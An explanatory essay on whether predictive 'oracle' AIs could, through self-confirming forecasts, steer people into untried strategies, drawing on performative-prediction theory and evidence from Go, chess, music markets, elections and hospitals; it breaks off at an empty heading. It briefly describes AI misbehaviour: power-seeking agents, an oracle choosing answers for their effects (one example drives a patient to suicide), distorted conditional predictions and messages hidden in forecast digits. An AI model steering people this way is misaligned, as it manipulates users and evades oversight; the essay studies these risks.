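# Whether an AI that only makes predictions could steer people into strategies no one has tried

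## Systems that only predict, and predictions that make themselves true

A predictive AI, which researchers often call an oracle, is an AI whose only output is predictions or answers. It doesn't send emails, run code or move money, so it changes the world only when someone reads its output and acts differently as a result. A weather model is roughly this kind of system. A far more capable one could give the probability of a war, a company's profit next year, or the chance that a drug will work.

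AI safety researchers became interested in oracles mostly because they worry about agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual worry. Staying switched on and gaining power help a system reach almost any goal, so a capable enough agent may come to seek both, whatever its designers asked for. The paper proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", a system whose training rewards explaining data and estimating probabilities. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a larger system built around such a predictor, in which separate software called the scaffold receives the goal and proposes a step, such as deploying a software patch, and the predictor only estimates what would follow from it.

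The hope, as Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, summarises it, is that a system which only reports its estimates cannot pick up a drive to reshape the world. But a report can reshape the world without any drive behind it. Bengio and colleagues say as much: a forecast of an election can change the election. (One of their remedies is to ask for counterfactual predictions, which describe what would happen if nobody ever read the prediction.)

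### A rumour at the bank

The standard example of a prediction that changes what it predicts is a bank run. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told an invented story about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932 whose depositors hear that it cannot pay them. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks a bank run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. A neighbour sees this, comes to believe the same and withdraws his. Each withdrawal makes the next more likely, until the withdrawals cause the bank to fail. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by astronomers' predictions of its return.

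Suppose that instead of a rumour, a forecaster announces a probability P that the bank will fail this month, and everyone reads it. The *reaction function*, f, is the rule that gives the outcome, or its probability, after the forecaster announces P. The *baseline outcome* is what would happen if nobody read any prediction.

Suppose the baseline risk of failure is 2%. If the forecaster announces 2%, nobody queues and the risk stays at 2%. If she announces 50%, she frightens enough depositors to push the risk to 80%, so her forecast is wrong. If she announces 95%, she sets off a run that makes failure 95% likely, and she is right. A prediction that is still correct after its announcement, so that f(P) = P, is a *self-confirming prediction*, or mathematically a fixed point. Both 2% and 95% qualify here. For the comet, f is flat because the announcement doesn't affect the outcome, so only the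 baseline prediction can be correct.

Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy", reserved the term for a belief that is false at the start. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening and think the belief was true all along. The condition f(P) = P includes neither requirement, so it also covers forecasts that would have been right anyway. To tell these apart from self-fulfilling prophecies, Biggs asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Machine-learning researchers use *performative prediction* as the general name for prediction that changes the thing predicted.

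The reaction function describes the result of people's choices but not the choices themselves. A *strategy space* is the set of all courses of action open to a person or group, including those nobody has thought of. In the bank story, only two of a depositor's options matter, leaving the money in or taking it out. A company's founder has an enormous strategy space, with products, markets, partners and ways of giving up that she will never consider. An *unexplored strategy* is an available course of action that the people who could take it have not tried or considered. A bank run involves no unexplored strategies, because everybody in the queue already knew that depositors can withdraw their money.

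One more piece of background concerns how to grade a forecaster. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading probabilities under which honest reports score best, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error is a common choice: the penalty is (1 − P)² if the bank fails and P² if it survives. If the true chance of failure is q, and nothing the forecaster says can move it, her expected penalty is

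(P − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when P = q. She does best by saying what she believes.

That guarantee goes once q depends on P. Put f(P) in place of q, and the first term vanishes at every self-confirming prediction, but the second usually does not. In the bank example the expected penalty is about 0.020 for announcing 2% and about 0.048 for announcing 95%. Both forecasts are correct, and one still scores better, because of the outcome it brings about. Here the better score goes with the surviving bank. If a forecast of 99% also confirmed itself, its penalty would be about 0.010, and the better score would go with ruin. (This is arithmetic about the rule. Whether any actual training process exploits the difference is another matter.)

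### Can a public prediction of a social event be correct?

Social scientists argued about this long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. The economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can negate itself (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Merton also noted this possibility in a footnote and called it the "suicidal prophecy". Heitzig counts the philosopher Karl Popper among the doubters because of what Popper in 1957 called the "Oedipus effect", the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts.

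Two 1954 papers, Herbert Simon's on election polls and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* on a commodity market, showed that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the prediction, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

The idea is easy to see on a graph with the announced probability P along the bottom and the resulting probability f(P) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right is the line f(P) = P. The curve of f cannot lie below the diagonal at the left edge, because no probability is less than 0, or above it at the right edge, because none is more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast is correct wherever they meet. The 1954 papers used a more general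 result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, to cover several quantities at once.

A forecast can come true even when people do the opposite of what they expect others to do. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) uses the example of drivers who choose between two routes and try to avoid the crowd. Suppose that when a forecast says a share P of drivers will take route A, a share 1 − P takes it. A forecast of 80% then produces 20%, which is Morgenstern's problem, but a forecast of 50% produces 50% and so comes true.

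The proof requires the curve to be continuous, though. If every driver takes route A when the forecast is below half and route B otherwise, the curve drops from 1 to 0 without crossing the diagonal, so no single forecast is correct. Drivers and voters also come in whole numbers, so the smooth curve is an approximation, though a reasonable one for large crowds. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) describes a less artificial limit. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

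Palacio-Vera points out that in the model of Grunberg and Modigliani, a forecaster must know the entire reaction function, including how far people will believe her. So a correct prediction could exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is. Perdomo, however, shows that learning algorithms can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, without knowing f in advance and even when f jumps, as long as the outcomes are bounded and the predictor may randomise. Matching on average can be a weak guarantee. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to predict 49% or 51% for the all-or-nothing drivers above. Her average forecast is one half, and on average half the drivers take route A, but each morning she is far off because either all of them take it or none do.

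### Many correct answers, and no promise that they are good

The 1954 result guarantees at least one crossing, but it doesn't establish how many there are or whether anyone would want the outcome at any of them.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money the startup gets and how hard everyone works. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct once announced. The answer 0.8 is unstable, because announcing a slightly different number leads to a chance of success even further from 0.8. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 0.4, but announcing 0.4 lowers it to about 0.31, by Heitzig's formula. If the oracle keeps announcing the corrected figure, the chance falls to about 0.23, then 0.17, and so on towards 0.1.

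So requiring accuracy rules out the chance the founder would have had without a prediction, but it doesn't determine whether the oracle gives her a 10% chance or a 90% one. Heitzig objects that any answer the oracle gives in effect decides the founder's future, on grounds that weren't in her question.

Palacio-Vera describes a case that constrains the forecast even less. If all the depositors of a bank do what they expect the others to do, any forecast they fully believe comes true. The curve then lies along the diagonal for its whole length, so the forecaster can't decide what to announce by asking which forecast would be correct.

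Perdomo constructs a case in which predictions pass very demanding tests of agreement with outcomes but explain none of the variation in those outcomes. He calls such predictions performatively stable (best given the outcomes they bring about) but not performatively optimal (best once their own effect on the outcome is counted). Morgenstern was too pessimistic about whether correct public forecasts exist, but the proofs against him don't show that such forecasts are informative.

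### Armstrong's question

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked how far a self-confirming prediction could move people from their ordinary behaviour. He described a puzzle in which a donor always gives a pound less than the forecast, so the only correct forecast is zero, however large the original cheque. He was more concerned with new courses of action. He reasoned that an advanced AI would be powerful partly because it could reach objectives by means people had never imagined. A predictive AI cannot carry out such a plan, but its predictions might cause people to "unlock new corners of strategy space".

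Armstrong named two conditions that decide whether a system limited to prediction would have this effect:

- How strongly predictions from the exotic corners confirm themselves, by comparison with ordinary predictions.
- Whether the AI could explore those corners well enough to find self-confirming predictions there.

How exotic and mundane predictions compare depends on the shape of f. Its graph may narrowly miss the diagonal at an ordinary forecast and meet it exactly at a bizarre one. The condition about exploring depends on the predictor. If its model of the world cannot represent a strange chain of events, it cannot search for a forecast that depends on one.

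Two claims are easily confused here but need different evidence. The first is that predictions have effects, which the bank run illustrates and hardly anyone disputes. The second is that a predictor selects its predictions for their effects, meaning that something in its training or design favours an answer because of what the answer will bring about. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept the first claim and design their system so that no such selection takes place. They call their predictor "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for the consequences of its published answers, though it may forecast them.

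The remaining claim, that the effects include strategies nobody had tried, doesn't follow from either of the others. A predictor could favour answers for their effects for years and cause only familiar events, such as bank runs. A predictor that gives no weight to those effects could still publish an honest prediction so odd that a reader looks for an explanation and discovers a new strategy.

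## How a prediction can lead people to a strategy they had not considered

Armstrong's main example is a company worth £1 million that earns about £100,000 a year. Its owner asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit.

If the AI answers "zero", the owner assumes that a disaster is coming, so she closes the firm and perhaps starts another in a different line of business. The prediction then comes true because the closed firm earns nothing.

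If the AI answers "£10 million", she is puzzled, because that is ten times what the whole company is worth. She goes through its projects looking for one that could pay that much. Most are safe, but one is an enormous gamble, so she cancels the rest and puts all the company's money into it. With the extra money, the project succeeds.

If the answer is "zero", the owner stops considering running the firm as before. Closing it isn't an unexplored strategy, because every owner knows that companies can close. If the answer is "£10 million", she learns that she has overlooked or dismissed a very profitable option, but not which one, so she has to find it herself.

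The two answers also come true under different conditions. An owner can bring her profits down to zero whenever she likes, so a forecast of zero can come true just because she believes it, even if no disaster was ahead of the firm. Her trust in the AI can't make a forecast of £10 million come true unless one of her projects could earn that much.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, repeats a reader's example that works like the forecast of zero. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and an AI answers that he will soon die whatever he does. He believes it and kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. That AI picks its answer for its effect, whereas the owner in Armstrong's example might close her firm after a forecast that neither a person nor a training process had selected to make her do so.

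### What the gamble would have to pay

Suppose the risky project succeeds 60% of the time and pays nothing when it fails. For "£10 million" to be correct in expectation, meaning right on average over many such firms, a success must pay £10 million divided by 0.6, or about £16.7 million. (If a failure also costs the £1 million that the firm is worth, a success must pay about £17.3 million.)

If a success pays only £10 million, the expected profit is £6 million, so the prediction is £4 million too high even though the owner did exactly what it prompted her to do. The gamble would still be a much better plan than the old business. But a project with a 1% chance of paying £10 million has an expected profit of £100,000, whatever figure the AI announces, and she already earns that much at far less risk.

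The owner could also pick the wrong project. If two risky projects look equally promising and one is worthless, she will choose correctly about half the time, so a success would have to pay about £33 million for the forecast to be right. An accurate predictor therefore has to estimate how well she will search for a good project, as well as which projects are available.

Her search makes sense only if the forecast takes into account the fact that she will read it. If she had asked for a counterfactual prediction, "£10 million" would mean that the firm was already on course to earn that much, and cancelling all the other projects might be a serious mistake.

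### Revealing a strategy and creating an outcome

A prediction *reveals* a strategy if the strategy would have worked just as well for someone who thought of it independently and told nobody. Some predictions instead *create* an outcome, because people's belief in them makes it happen, as in a bank run.

Biggs's test doesn't separate the two cases, because in both a different belief would have led to a different outcome. A better test holds the action fixed and changes only the belief. A depositor who leaves her money in the bank will keep or lose it depending on what the other depositors believe, whereas a company that drills for oil in a given spot will find the same amount whatever anyone believes.

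The reaction function can be split up to show this. Write π(a | P) for the chance that the owner takes action a after reading prediction P, and v(a, P) for the average profit from that action once people have read P. Then

f(P) = Σ π(a | P) × v(a, P),

where Σ means adding up over all the actions she might take. When a prediction only reveals, P changes the chances π and leaves the profits v alone. In that case f(P) is a weighted average of the profits from the available actions, so it can never be higher than the profit from the best of them. Any forecast above that ceiling will be wrong, however strongly people believe it.

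When people's belief in a prediction affects the result, the prediction can raise the best result they can achieve. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a simulation in which investors and consumers respond to predictions about 26 fictional companies. After a prediction is read, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the prediction is 6. The correct prediction is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. With that prediction, the company earns 75% more than it would have otherwise, without trying anything new.

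Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by giving it as the answer. The oracle is then, they write, "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

In many real cases, a forecast would both reveal an opportunity and increase its value. Suppose the owner's project pays £12.5 million if it succeeds, and a published forecast attracts investors who raise the chance of success from 60% to 80%. If she had found the project on her own, it would have been worth £7.5 million on average. After the forecast, it is worth £10 million. The investors' belief in the forecast created a quarter of that expected profit, and the rest was available without it.

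### Asking about many actions at once

The owner in Armstrong's example has to work backwards from a surprising number to a plan that could explain it. A more natural approach would be to list everything the firm might do, ask for the expected profit from each, and choose the most profitable.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Such a "tool" would calculate which action best meets the user's criterion and show it alongside other actions that scored well, whereas an "agent" would make the same calculation and carry out the action. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would have no aim of its own.

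Economists had proposed something similar with people as the predictors. Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* suggested a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets estimate it both on the condition that a policy passes and on the condition that it doesn't. The market cancels any bet whose condition isn't met. If estimated welfare is clearly higher with the policy, the policy becomes law. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* apply the same idea to a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, with the share price as the measure.

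The predictions on such a menu don't need to be self-confirming. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a prediction affects the outcome through the action people take in response, so a prediction that already assumes the action has no such effect. In the notation above, the owner asks for each v and makes the choice between actions, π, herself. This works only if nobody else's belief affects the outcome. If her investors also read the menu, v depends on the prediction again.

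The conditional predictions as a whole still influence what happens, because they determine which plan the owner chooses. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) counts conditional predictions as performative for this reason, and Hudson shows that a predictor rewarded for accuracy can gain by distorting them. But even a predictor with no incentive to distort its predictions would lead the owner to an unfamiliar plan whenever that plan was the best one.

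The predictor also does not have to favour any particular result. Kim and Perdomo (2023) study cases like a school district that predicts which students will fail to graduate and then helps them. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, they prove that a single predictor, which estimates each person's outcome under each possible decision, can supply a nearly optimal decision rule for many different goals, including goals that directly conflict. An official who wants more students to graduate and an official who only wants accurate forecasts could use the same estimates and make different choices, each based on their own goal.

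### Who writes the list

A menu can only lead people to strategies that a person or program has put on it. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a loop over "all possible actions", and Yudkowsky objected that no real program can do this. Google Maps, for example, doesn't check every route. A program that can predict the result of any action may still be unable to find the best one. Anyone can verify exactly what a given sequence of moves will do to a Rubik's Cube, yet it took decades of mathematics and computing to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. The strategies a user sees therefore depend heavily on which candidates the search finds.

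If the owner writes the list herself, she may end up doing something she has never tried, but it will be something she had already thought of. Ideas she hasn't thought of have to come from another source. AI researchers already have one in language models, which now produce ideas for experiments much faster than anyone can run them.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could choose between such ideas. The model read a description of a training setup and a proposed change, such as a new way of adjusting the learning rate, and predicted how much the change would help. The researchers then grouped the changes into sets of 16 and picked the three with the best predictions from each set. They had real results for all 16, so they could calculate how much improvement they lost by missing the best one. This loss fell by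 58% on average when the model could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setup, and by 52% when the records came from other setups.

In a longer test, where an automated researcher chose 24 experiments over several rounds, having records from the same setup made the best improvement found 15.8% larger. All these comparisons are with the same model without records, so they measure the value of experience, not how much better the model is than a human researcher. They are still an unusually clean case of revealing, since a neural network doesn't perform better because someone predicted that it would.

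In one of the failures, a change to the training algorithm made things worse because the setup already used a version of that algorithm. A simple statistical method, which based each prediction on the results of similar past experiments, had predicted an improvement because most changes like it had helped elsewhere. The language model predicted the damage almost exactly, even without any records. A predictor needs some model of why past strategies worked to be reliable about new ones.

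*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right for 77% of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The gap is only seven pairs, so it is weak evidence that the model is better than experts, but the experts' score is decent evidence that they find the task very hard. If they do, and they trust a predictor, its ranking may largely determine which new ideas anyone tries.

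Even one-word answers can do a lot of sorting. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models whose only output is the winner of a pair, so that researchers can shortlist many ideas before running anything. Take 16 ideas in a knockout tournament, which has four rounds. If each comparison is right 77% of the time, independently of the others, the best idea wins about 35% of the time, against 6% for a random draw. (Real errors would be more common between closely matched ideas, so 35% is probably generous.)

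### When the best-looking option is a mistake

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted profit from a long list tends to favour overestimates. Suppose the owner asks about a hundred plans that would all earn nothing, and the predictor has a 2% chance of wildly overrating each one. There is about an 87% chance that at least one plan will look very profitable, in which case she will choose an overrated plan. Unfamiliar plans are especially risky because there is less past experience to correct the predictor's estimates.

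An accurate prediction can also mislead people who judge actions by a flawed measure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a predictor that forecasts what cameras will show. If people always choose the action for which it forecasts the most happy humans on camera, they may choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. The predictor has made no error and has no preference about the result. The people using it searched many actions for a high score and found an unexpected way to get one.

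A third problem is that a conditional prediction may not describe the effect of the action. Hanson calls this "decision selection bias" in his slides. Boards tend to dismiss chief executives when a company is in trouble, so the share price expected after a dismissal may be low even if dismissing this particular executive would help. Kim and Perdomo avoid the problem by learning from data in which decisions were made at random. But this only works if someone has already tried every decision being considered, which rules out unexplored strategies. To predict the results of those, a system has to extrapolate from information about other actions, as the language models above do, with more risk of error.

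### How much each kind of answer can suggest

The owner could put her question in several forms, and each leaves her with a different amount to work out.

| Form of answer | Example | What the owner must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | An expected profit of £10 million | The plan, and an idea of how risky it is |
| Probability | A 60% chance of earning over £10 million | The plan, and the target to ask about |
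| Menu of conditional predictions | An expected profit for each of 16 plans | The list of plans, unless a program writes it |
| Free text | A predicted annual report for next year | Possibly nothing |

An expected profit of £10 million could mean a safe £10 million or a 1% chance of £1 billion, and a person using the prediction would look for very different projects in each case. The probability of making at least £10 million helps distinguish the two, but the person has to think of that target before asking about it.

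The amount of information each of these forms can carry limits what an answer can contain, but is a poor guide to what it will suggest. A yes or no carries one bit, a probability in whole percentages just under seven, and a profit in whole pounds up to £10 million about 23, while a page of text carries thousands. A short answer can still lead to a strange strategy, but most of the strategy has to be in the question or in the reader's head. The owner could make use of "£10 million" only because the gamble was already among her projects. (Armstrong also imagined a profit figure with a message coded into its digits, which would get around this.) A plain "yes" is enough to send her into a new business if she asked whether that business would make her rich.

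A prediction written as free text could contain a complete strategy that no reader had considered. Hubinger and colleagues describe telling a language model that a researcher has started a project, then asking for a document about the project's outcome a year later. To write it accurately, the model has to predict what the researcher would discover in the meantime. The discovery may then appear in the text, even though the output is still only a prediction of a document.

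A model that predicts what people would plausibly write today will leave out ideas that nobody today would have, even if it could work them out. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, the title of a paper claiming a full solution to AI alignment, and it produced text explaining that there was no single solution. When they added a research organisation's name to the title, the output at least appeared to attempt one.

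When free-text output does supply a new strategy, people may be able to follow it without understanding it. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI outputs a DNA sequence with the claim that it will produce a protein that cures cancer, and no human can check whether the protein will fold as claimed. The owner in Armstrong's example, by contrast, had to look through her projects and see how one of them could earn £10 million before she bet the company on it.

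## Evidence that people change course after seeing a prediction

Armstrong's company owner is fictional, so her decision to bet the firm on one neglected project isn't evidence of how real people behave. The best evidence about new strategies comes from Go and chess, because computer programs have played both games better than any human for years and professional players study with them. The best evidence about self-fulfilling predictions comes from a music website, with weaker evidence from elections, hospitals and banks.

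### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. A program that only predicted human moves would almost never have suggested it. AlphaGo found the move because it also estimated which moves lead to wins.

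Similar programs, known as engines, became available to the public in 2017. An engine predicts the chance of winning after each possible move, which gives the player something like the owner's menu of conditional predictions. It also gives advice by recommending a move, usually the one with the best estimate. A player can copy that move without understanding it. But a player who sees that an unusual move has a better estimated chance of winning than the standard one still has to work out why, much as the owner had to work out how her firm could earn £10 million.

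*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the one that KataGo, a Go engine, would have chosen. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's move 52%, the professional scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

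Players also departed from earlier games sooner. In each game, the researchers looked for the *novel move*, the first one that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the records. Novel moves tend to come later as the records fill up, but they began to come earlier after the engines appeared. They also got better. Before the engines, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar move at the same stage of a game. Familiar moves then improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which left novel moves only 0.09 points behind.

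Shin and colleagues ran several tests that suggest players did more than memorise engine moves. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the records, as if engines had played them just before 2016, so that copying an engine's discovery would no longer count as novelty.

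So memorising can't be the whole explanation, though people probably do a fair amount of it. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-style program much more often since 2017.

A more serious limit for the question about predictions is that the records show moves but not how players prepared, so they can't separate players who studied the win estimates from players who copied the recommendations. KataGo also rates the moves, so a player who learns to play like an engine will score well for that alone. Engines beat everyone, though, so their style is a good guide to what wins. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novel moves caused the improvement or only accompanied it.

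A natural experiment provides better evidence that the engines caused the improvement. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, report that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source engine, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The same review cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality held fairly steady until a free engine came out in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The army comparison is strong evidence that access to an engine matters, but it doesn't show which part of the engine's output the players used.

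### How new the new moves were

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) sorts 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves. Only 256 combinations appear, and the eight most common account for 90% of games.

The engines did disturb this mix. The year-to-year change in openings jumped in 2018, but fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. Beheim mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves and found no new cluster after 2016. By contrast, young professionals in Japan tried radically new openings on a much larger scale in the early 1930s.

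These results are compatible with the rise in novelty because the two studies measure different things. Shin and colleagues count a game as new once one move differs from every earlier game, and more than half of their novel moves come before move 10. Beheim counts whole families of openings. The engines seem to have led professionals to many new variations within families they already knew.

One reason may be that there were few other good openings to find. Engines that learned without any human games still ended up with openings much like the ones people already played. A company owner choosing between products and markets doesn't have centuries of recorded attempts at her exact problem, so the evidence from Go may understate how much a strong predictor could change her strategy.

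A trusted evaluation can also lead people to abandon a strategy. In one Go opening, a reply at K16 grew more popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, singled it out as poor. Professionals stopped playing it shortly afterwards, as Beheim recounts. Once nobody played the move, no new games could show whether he was wrong. If one player's judgment could end the use of a move, an engine that every professional consults could do the same to many moves, and more quickly.

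### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from the program that human players lacked.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns, which they called concepts, that would explain why it preferred one line of play to another. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, a test that removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

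In the next stage, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four improved. The largest gain was from 0 of 12 puzzles solved to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

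In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where it provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White can then sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Players already knew each idea, but the combination was new enough for a grandmaster to call the plan "not natural".

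This is the clearest case of people picking up unfamiliar strategies from a machine, but it is very small. The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, and tested the grandmasters on puzzles rather than in tournaments. The grandmasters also saw AlphaZero's moves, which are advice, rather than its estimated chances of winning.

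Schut and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the lesson only primed the grandmasters to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, though they doubt this would affect such experienced players much. Priming would be a flaw in their experiment, but it would be an interesting result for Armstrong's question, because his company owner had only a hint of that kind. A simple test would be to tell one group of players that a position contains a much better move than the obvious one, without showing them the move.

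### A music chart turned upside down

In a game of Go, players can't win just because everyone expects them to. A song can become popular that way.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes an online music market in which 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs. The site displayed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. At one point the researchers inverted these figures, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular and vice versa. Although a download count describes past choices, a visitor can easily read it as a forecast of which songs are worth hearing.

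For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs that had done badly gained downloads because they appeared to be doing well. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted chart as a whole did not come true. People also downloaded fewer songs in total.

Applying Biggs's test to most historical cases takes guesswork, because nobody can observe what a different belief would have led to. In this experiment, the researchers changed the belief themselves and observed the result, so it is unusually good evidence of self-confirmation. Its main limitation is that visitors had little to lose, only a few minutes spent on songs they didn't know.

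The recovery of the best songs fits an earlier experiment with 14,341 participants, reported in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict, but the best songs rarely did poorly. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt describes how such a recovery can work. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices give later visitors a reason to choose the better option too, so it gains ground and may take the lead.

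A song's quality limits how far the reaction function can follow the announcement. A false chart position can make a mediocre song much more popular, but an excellent song ranked falsely low will eventually gain popularity anyway.

A commercial platform can make this kind of change whenever it reorders its results. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works on performative prediction, describes a measure called "performative power", the impact a firm can have on people's behaviour. A firm with a lot of it can steer people towards whatever earns the firm the most. But like the music site, such a platform moves people between options already on its list.

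### Published chances of winning an election

American news coverage of elections has shifted from the latest polls towards forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning. These forecasts can make a close race look like a safe lead. For example, if a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning.

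In a survey experiment with a national sample, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021, *Projecting Confidence*) found that participants were substantially more certain about who would win a hypothetical race after seeing a chance of winning than after seeing the equivalent vote share and margin of error. Messing's account of the study gives p-values below 10⁻¹¹, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

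The evidence about voting itself is less direct. Westwood and colleagues conclude that forecasts reduce turnout, but according to Pew Research Center, the finding comes from an economic game in which people voted less when the forecast chance of winning was very high or very low. A game can isolate the effect of a forecast, but real voters also have habits, loyalties and campaigners at the door, any of which could matter more.

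After the 2016 presidential election, Hillary Clinton recalled people apologising to her for not voting because they had assumed she would win without them. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* quotes her, but says the researchers' work can't settle whether forecasts decided that election.

Even if a forecast lowers turnout, it might not make the outcome it predicts more likely. If it makes the favourite's supporters complacent, it reduces the favourite's chance of winning. If it discourages the other side, it increases that chance. If equal numbers stay home on both sides, the result doesn't change. In every case, voters are choosing between voting and not voting, which are both familiar options.

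### Hospitals, lenders and company reports

Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that estimate how likely a patient is to die. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and offer supportive care instead, after which the patient dies.

The resulting data can hide the mistake. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, when full treatment would save 20 of them. If the doctors withdraw treatment from everyone and all 100 die, the model will look too optimistic in the hospital's records. Retraining on those records would push the estimate towards 100%, and nothing in the data would then contradict it.

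Models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital can go wrong in the opposite direction. If a patient flagged as high-risk gets extra follow-up care and stays well as a result, the prediction has helped the patient but turned out wrong. A new model trained on such cases may underestimate the risk for similar patients and stop flagging them.

Lending works more like the mortality example. When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that the bank could predict the risk separately for each interest rate, which is a small menu of conditional predictions. They think it is harder to fix the problem that customers may change their payment patterns to appear safer.

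Both surveys use these cases to explain how feedback works. The cases give good reason to expect self-confirming predictions in hospitals and banks, but they don't measure how many patients died or borrowers defaulted because of such predictions. The actions involved, such as withdrawing treatment or raising an interest rate, are also routine.

People sometimes invent new behaviour in response to a predictor. After a finance-specific list of negative words was published in 2011, companies that expected algorithms to read their reports cut back on those words more than on near-synonyms that weren't on the list. Nobody had a reason to write this way before such algorithms existed. But the companies were responding to how the software would score them rather than to a surprising prediction.

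### Looking for both effects in one case

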